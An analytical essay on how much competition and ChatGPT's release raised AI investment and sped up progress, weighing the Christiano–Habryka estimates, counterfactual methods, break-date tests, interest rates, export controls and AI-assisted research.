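I think computing power changed much less than spending did. Chips were scarce in 2023 and data centers take years to build, so extra money could not make training compute grow much faster. Developers also plan in multiples. OpenAI, for example, raised compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT generation. If a laboratory chooses the next multiple first and then looks for the money, investment will always be just enough to pay for it, until investors refuse. Competition may have mattered mainly by keeping investors willing to fund the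 next multiple for longer.

### How much ChatGPT added to investment

The best-known estimate of the effect comes from the comments on a blog post, Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Christiano was defending work he had led at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation.

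Christiano at first called this unreasonable and asked Habryka how much total investment there was. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He thought that the total varied by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depended on which products took off:

$200–500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50–125 billion

ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which Habryka thought was about right for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano had objected that if every important event had such a large effect, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation. He later withdrew part of this objection, because the variances add up, not the effects themselves. For example, a standard deviation of $100 billion in yearly investment could come from 100 independent events worth $10 billion each, since 100 × 10² = 100².

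Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, he accepted the $10 billion, which is 2% to 5% of the assumed total. They still disagreed about how much sooner ChatGPT would bring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2% to 5% increase in investment would bring it forward by one to two weeks, and a single-year increase by less than one. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed it by one to four weeks, while Habryka's figure was 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT drew in was three to five times as effective as the average AI dollar because more of it was aimed directly at general intelligence. That alone would turn Christiano's one to two weeks into 3 to 10. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more.

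Christiano did not show how he got from percentages to weeks, but a simple formula gives about the same answer. If investment is growing anyway, a lasting increase moves the whole curve forward by

time gained = ln(1 + increase) / ln(yearly growth factor)

A given increase in investment saves more time when investment is growing more slowly. If investment grows 3x a year, as OpenAI's compute spending has recently, a 2% to 5% increase saves 0.9 to 2.3 weeks. If it grows 1.7x a year, as the big companies' capital expenditure has since 2023, the same increase saves 1.9 to 4.8 weeks.

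The assumed total was almost certainly too high. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $154 billion on all capital projects in 2023, including warehouses, and buyers worldwide spent about $39 billion on AI chips. One commenter at the time guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined, and objected that $50 billion from each of four big companies would pay for about 55,000 extra people at each, with their equipment. Habryka's range fits later years better. According to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Google, Meta and Amazon expected to spend between $490 billion and $520 billion in 2026.

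The same $10 billion is a 26% increase on the $39 billion spent on chips alone. By the formula, that equals 11 weeks at 3x a year, well inside Habryka's range. This is an upper estimate, because chips are only part of AI investment and the increase would have to last. But $10 billion may also be too low. The four companies plan to spend $230 billion to $250 billion more in 2026 than their pre-ChatGPT trend implied. If ChatGPT caused even a twentieth of that excess, the effect in 2026 alone would exceed Habryka's $10 billion. Christiano's one to two weeks therefore looks low to me, though for a reason neither side gave at the time.

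Christiano thought people had underestimated language models and would have found out anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have set off the same reaction, ChatGPT brought the race forward by at most about 15 weeks. Habryka thought an equivalent product was less certain, since only Anthropic had built a similar RLHF operation, largely with former OpenAI staff. A later commenter pointed to Bing's chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved too badly, in the commenter's view, to be a viable product.

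Christiano also argued that holding back spending leaves room for faster growth later, from a lower starting point, and he expected that growth to cancel most of the delay. An early start would then appear in the charts as a jump that fades, and a test for a lasting change of slope would not detect it.

### A world without rivals

Both men asked what would have happened without ChatGPT, which is a narrower question than what would have happened without competition, because Google, Microsoft and others could have started racing over some other product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares competing laboratories with coordinated ones, but it models a future period when AI systems speed up AI research. In the model, three competing laboratories get through that period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on the share of compute used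 for capabilities research.

This large gap is weak evidence about 2022. Gan took the 18 months from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would put half of their compute into such research, the share the model assumes at full speed. Total compute in the model doubles every six months whatever the laboratories do, so the model leaves out the possibility that a race might bring in more compute, which is the effect most at issue here. Halving the research share delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22. By the paper's formula, a delay to 69 months requires a share of about 0.06%. The paper is therefore comparing a race with a near-halt, whereas AI companies were already moving fast before ChatGPT.

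### Looking for a series the race did not touch

Economists usually estimate what would have happened without an event by looking at something the event didn't affect. In a difference-in-differences study, they subtract the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected group over the same period. In a synthetic control study, they build the unaffected group from several series, weighted so that together they closely follow the affected one before the event. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) uses this second method to test whether people began to use certain words more often after ChatGPT came out. It compares each word with a mix of other words that had followed the same path for six years.

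The paper lists three conditions, and AI investment does not clearly meet any of them. The first is that nobody anticipated the event, but Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment by April 2022. The second is a close match over a long period before the event, but detailed figures for AI chip sales begin only in 2022. The third is that the event did not affect the comparison series. But the race made AI chips scarce for every buyer, including universities and companies with no interest in chatbots, so they got less computing for their money.

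*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* describes Apple as a notable exception among the largest technology companies, with no comparably large rise in AI-related capital expenditure. Apple can't serve as a control, though, because it is only one company and it chose to stay cautious, possibly because it expected to gain less from AI than its rivals did.

The rest of the S&P 500 gives a broader but cruder comparison. The five largest AI investors' share of the index's capital expenditure rose from 13% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, so the ratio of their spending to everyone else's grew 2.9-fold ((30/70) / (13/87)). The comparison doesn't control for causes specific to cloud computing, and the period starts nearly three years before ChatGPT.

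Several studies have used these methods on related questions:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) | Chinese firms and others in the same industries, before and after ChatGPT | More talk about AI, less real investment in it |
| *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024), citing another study | AI-related assets and unrelated ones, around ChatGPT's launch | Higher returns on the AI-related assets |
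| *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) | Firms more and less exposed to AI, late 2025 to mid-2026 | About 9.6% higher capital expenditure for each standard deviation of exposure |

None of these studies covers the spending of frontier developers around 2022, and no such study seems to exist. The result on asset returns suggests that ChatGPT surprised investors, even if it did not surprise Microsoft. The study of capital expenditure comes closest in method, but it examines spending after the release of a coding agent in September 2025. Firms may also invest because AI has become more useful to them, whether or not its developers are racing each other.

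### Breaks at the wrong dates

A simpler check, which needs no comparison group, is to test for a break at several dates. If the race caused a series to speed up, a break near the start of the race should look stronger than one at a date when nothing relevant happened. The table applies this check to the time horizon on METR's original tasks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Each row splits the series at a different model.

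| Dividing point | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 270 days | 151 days | 1.8x |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 203 days | 172 days | 1.2x |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 236 days | 113 days | 2.1x |

Splitting the series at the date closest to ChatGPT's release gives the smallest speed-up. Splitting it at GPT-3.5, eight months before the release, gives a much larger one, which could be reported as a sharp acceleration that began before the race. However, each rate depends on only two models, and GPT-4 did unusually well for its time, which makes growth before it look fast and growth after it look slow.

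Epoch AI effectively did the same check when it searched for a break in its capabilities index, and April 2024 fit better than the date of ChatGPT's release. Xiao and colleagues did not do this check for capability per parameter. The most useful date to try would be March 2022, when DeepMind published Chinchilla.

Testing false dates can weaken a causal claim but can't confirm it. If ChatGPT's release were the best-fitting date, anything else that happened that autumn would fit the timing equally well. The test would also miss a delayed effect of the race, such as larger training runs once new data centers opened.

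### Plans and statements from inside the companies

Budgets approved before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 would come closest to showing what companies planned to spend without the race that followed. A researcher could collect the spending forecasts and chip orders from October 2022 and subtract them from what the companies later spent. Nobody seems to have done this systematically, and public forecasts would not be enough, because they usually cover only the next year or so and capital expenditure began to rise sharply in 2024.

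Epoch AI, an outside forecaster, assumed in a 2023 paper that a large training run in 2025 would cost close to what Grok 4 is estimated to have cost. This is weak evidence that the race added little to the cost of the largest run, because the forecast's interval was very wide and the paper came out after ChatGPT, so its assumption may already reflect the race.

Internal documents can show motives. The clearest example is Nadella's April 2022 email about not becoming IBM, which shows that fear of losing a leading position was already behind a very large investment seven months before ChatGPT. That supports the view that competition drives AI spending, but it weakens the case that the chatbot race in particular did. Google's "code red" memo is good evidence that ChatGPT changed what people there worked on, but not that Google raised its budget.

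Lawsuits have made more documents of this kind public. The *'AI economics' directory*, a reading list by the writer Gwern, includes a strategy paper on ChatGPT for the first half of 2025 that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. This plan from 2024 can show whom the company saw as its rivals by then, but not what any company would have spent in 2023 without those rivals.

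Statements to investors are weaker evidence, because executives choose their reasons with an audience in mind. Meta, for instance, attributed its higher spending plans for 2026 to its Superintelligence Labs and its core business, which could reflect a race, strong demand, or both. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* found that the firms it studied talked more about AI after ChatGPT while their real investment fell relative to others in their industries. Those firms are not frontier developers, and the big American companies did spend the money. Still, counting how often executives mention AI or their competitors would be a poor way to measure the effect of competition.

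### Interest rates and export controls

Interest rates also changed around the time of ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve began raising them from near zero in March 2022, had them above 5% by mid-2023 and first cut them in September 2024. Higher rates should have held back investment in the first year after the release, especially at start-ups that depend on outside money, and lower rates should have helped it later, as capital expenditure climbed. A simple before-and-after comparison may therefore understate the effect of competition in 2023 and overstate it in 2025.

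The distortion is probably small for the largest companies. They paid for most of their data centers with cash from their businesses, and a change of a few percentage points in interest rates can't plausibly explain spending growth of 73% in a year. Other large companies faced the same rates and increased their investment far less. Interest rates may matter more from now on, as these companies borrow more.

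Smaller companies and the job market went through a deeper slump, so the choice of base year matters. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examines an index of AI hiring whose median across 27 countries averaged 2.7 from 2018 to 2020, fell to −4.3 in 2023 and reached 8.0 in 2025. The median rose 12.3 points from 2023 to 2025, after the race began, but 7 of those points only returned it to its 2018–2020 average. The decline began in 2021, before interest rates went up, so rates can't fully explain the slump either.

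The export controls came even closer to ChatGPT's release. On 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before it, the American government restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. A series with only a few data points a year is too coarse to separate the effects of the controls from those of ChatGPT. The controls could have sped up American developers by leaving them more chips during the shortage. They also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip, which would appear as faster progress in algorithmic efficiency. The controls probably had a modest effect on the world's total chip supply, since Nvidia's slower chip for China was a small part of chip spending.

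Chinese developers can't serve as a comparison group unaffected by the race. The controls cut off their access to the best chips at almost the same time as the race began, and these developers soon entered a chatbot race of their own.

### AI's own help with research

For the most recent data, a rival explanation to competition is that AI itself sped up research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on the company's own version of the capabilities index. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered four explanations: chance, an unusually large training run, general skills that carry over to ever longer tasks, and AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd found the first two the most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests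 that it was about five times as large.

Todd doubted the fourth because the estimated speedups were too small. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them four times as productive, but people tend to overestimate this, and he preferred an outside estimate of 1.6x. Research also needs compute, which AI assistants don't supply, so he put the effect on overall progress at only about 1.2x. If the same relationship holds at higher values, the staff's 4x would speed up progress only 1.7x, which agrees with Anthropic's own estimate of less than 2x.

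Todd's revenue figures show how competition can make combined revenue grow faster each year even if no single company's growth rate rises. The combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8x in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI grew 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. If one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5x a year, while another starts with 10% and grows 10x a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2x in the first year, 5.1x in the second and 6.6x in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total.

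METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic has since strengthened the case for AI's help with AI research as an explanation. The timing fits the expectation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that AI research would be substantially automated once the time horizon reached tens of hours, which it did during 2026. But AI's help came too late to explain the break in 2024.

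AI's help with research also differs from interest rates and export controls because competition may have produced it. If competition led companies to build capable coding agents sooner, the research those agents now do is one way competition speeds up progress. Subtracting that help would remove part of the effect being measured, but leaving it in would attribute to competition some help that might have arrived anyway.
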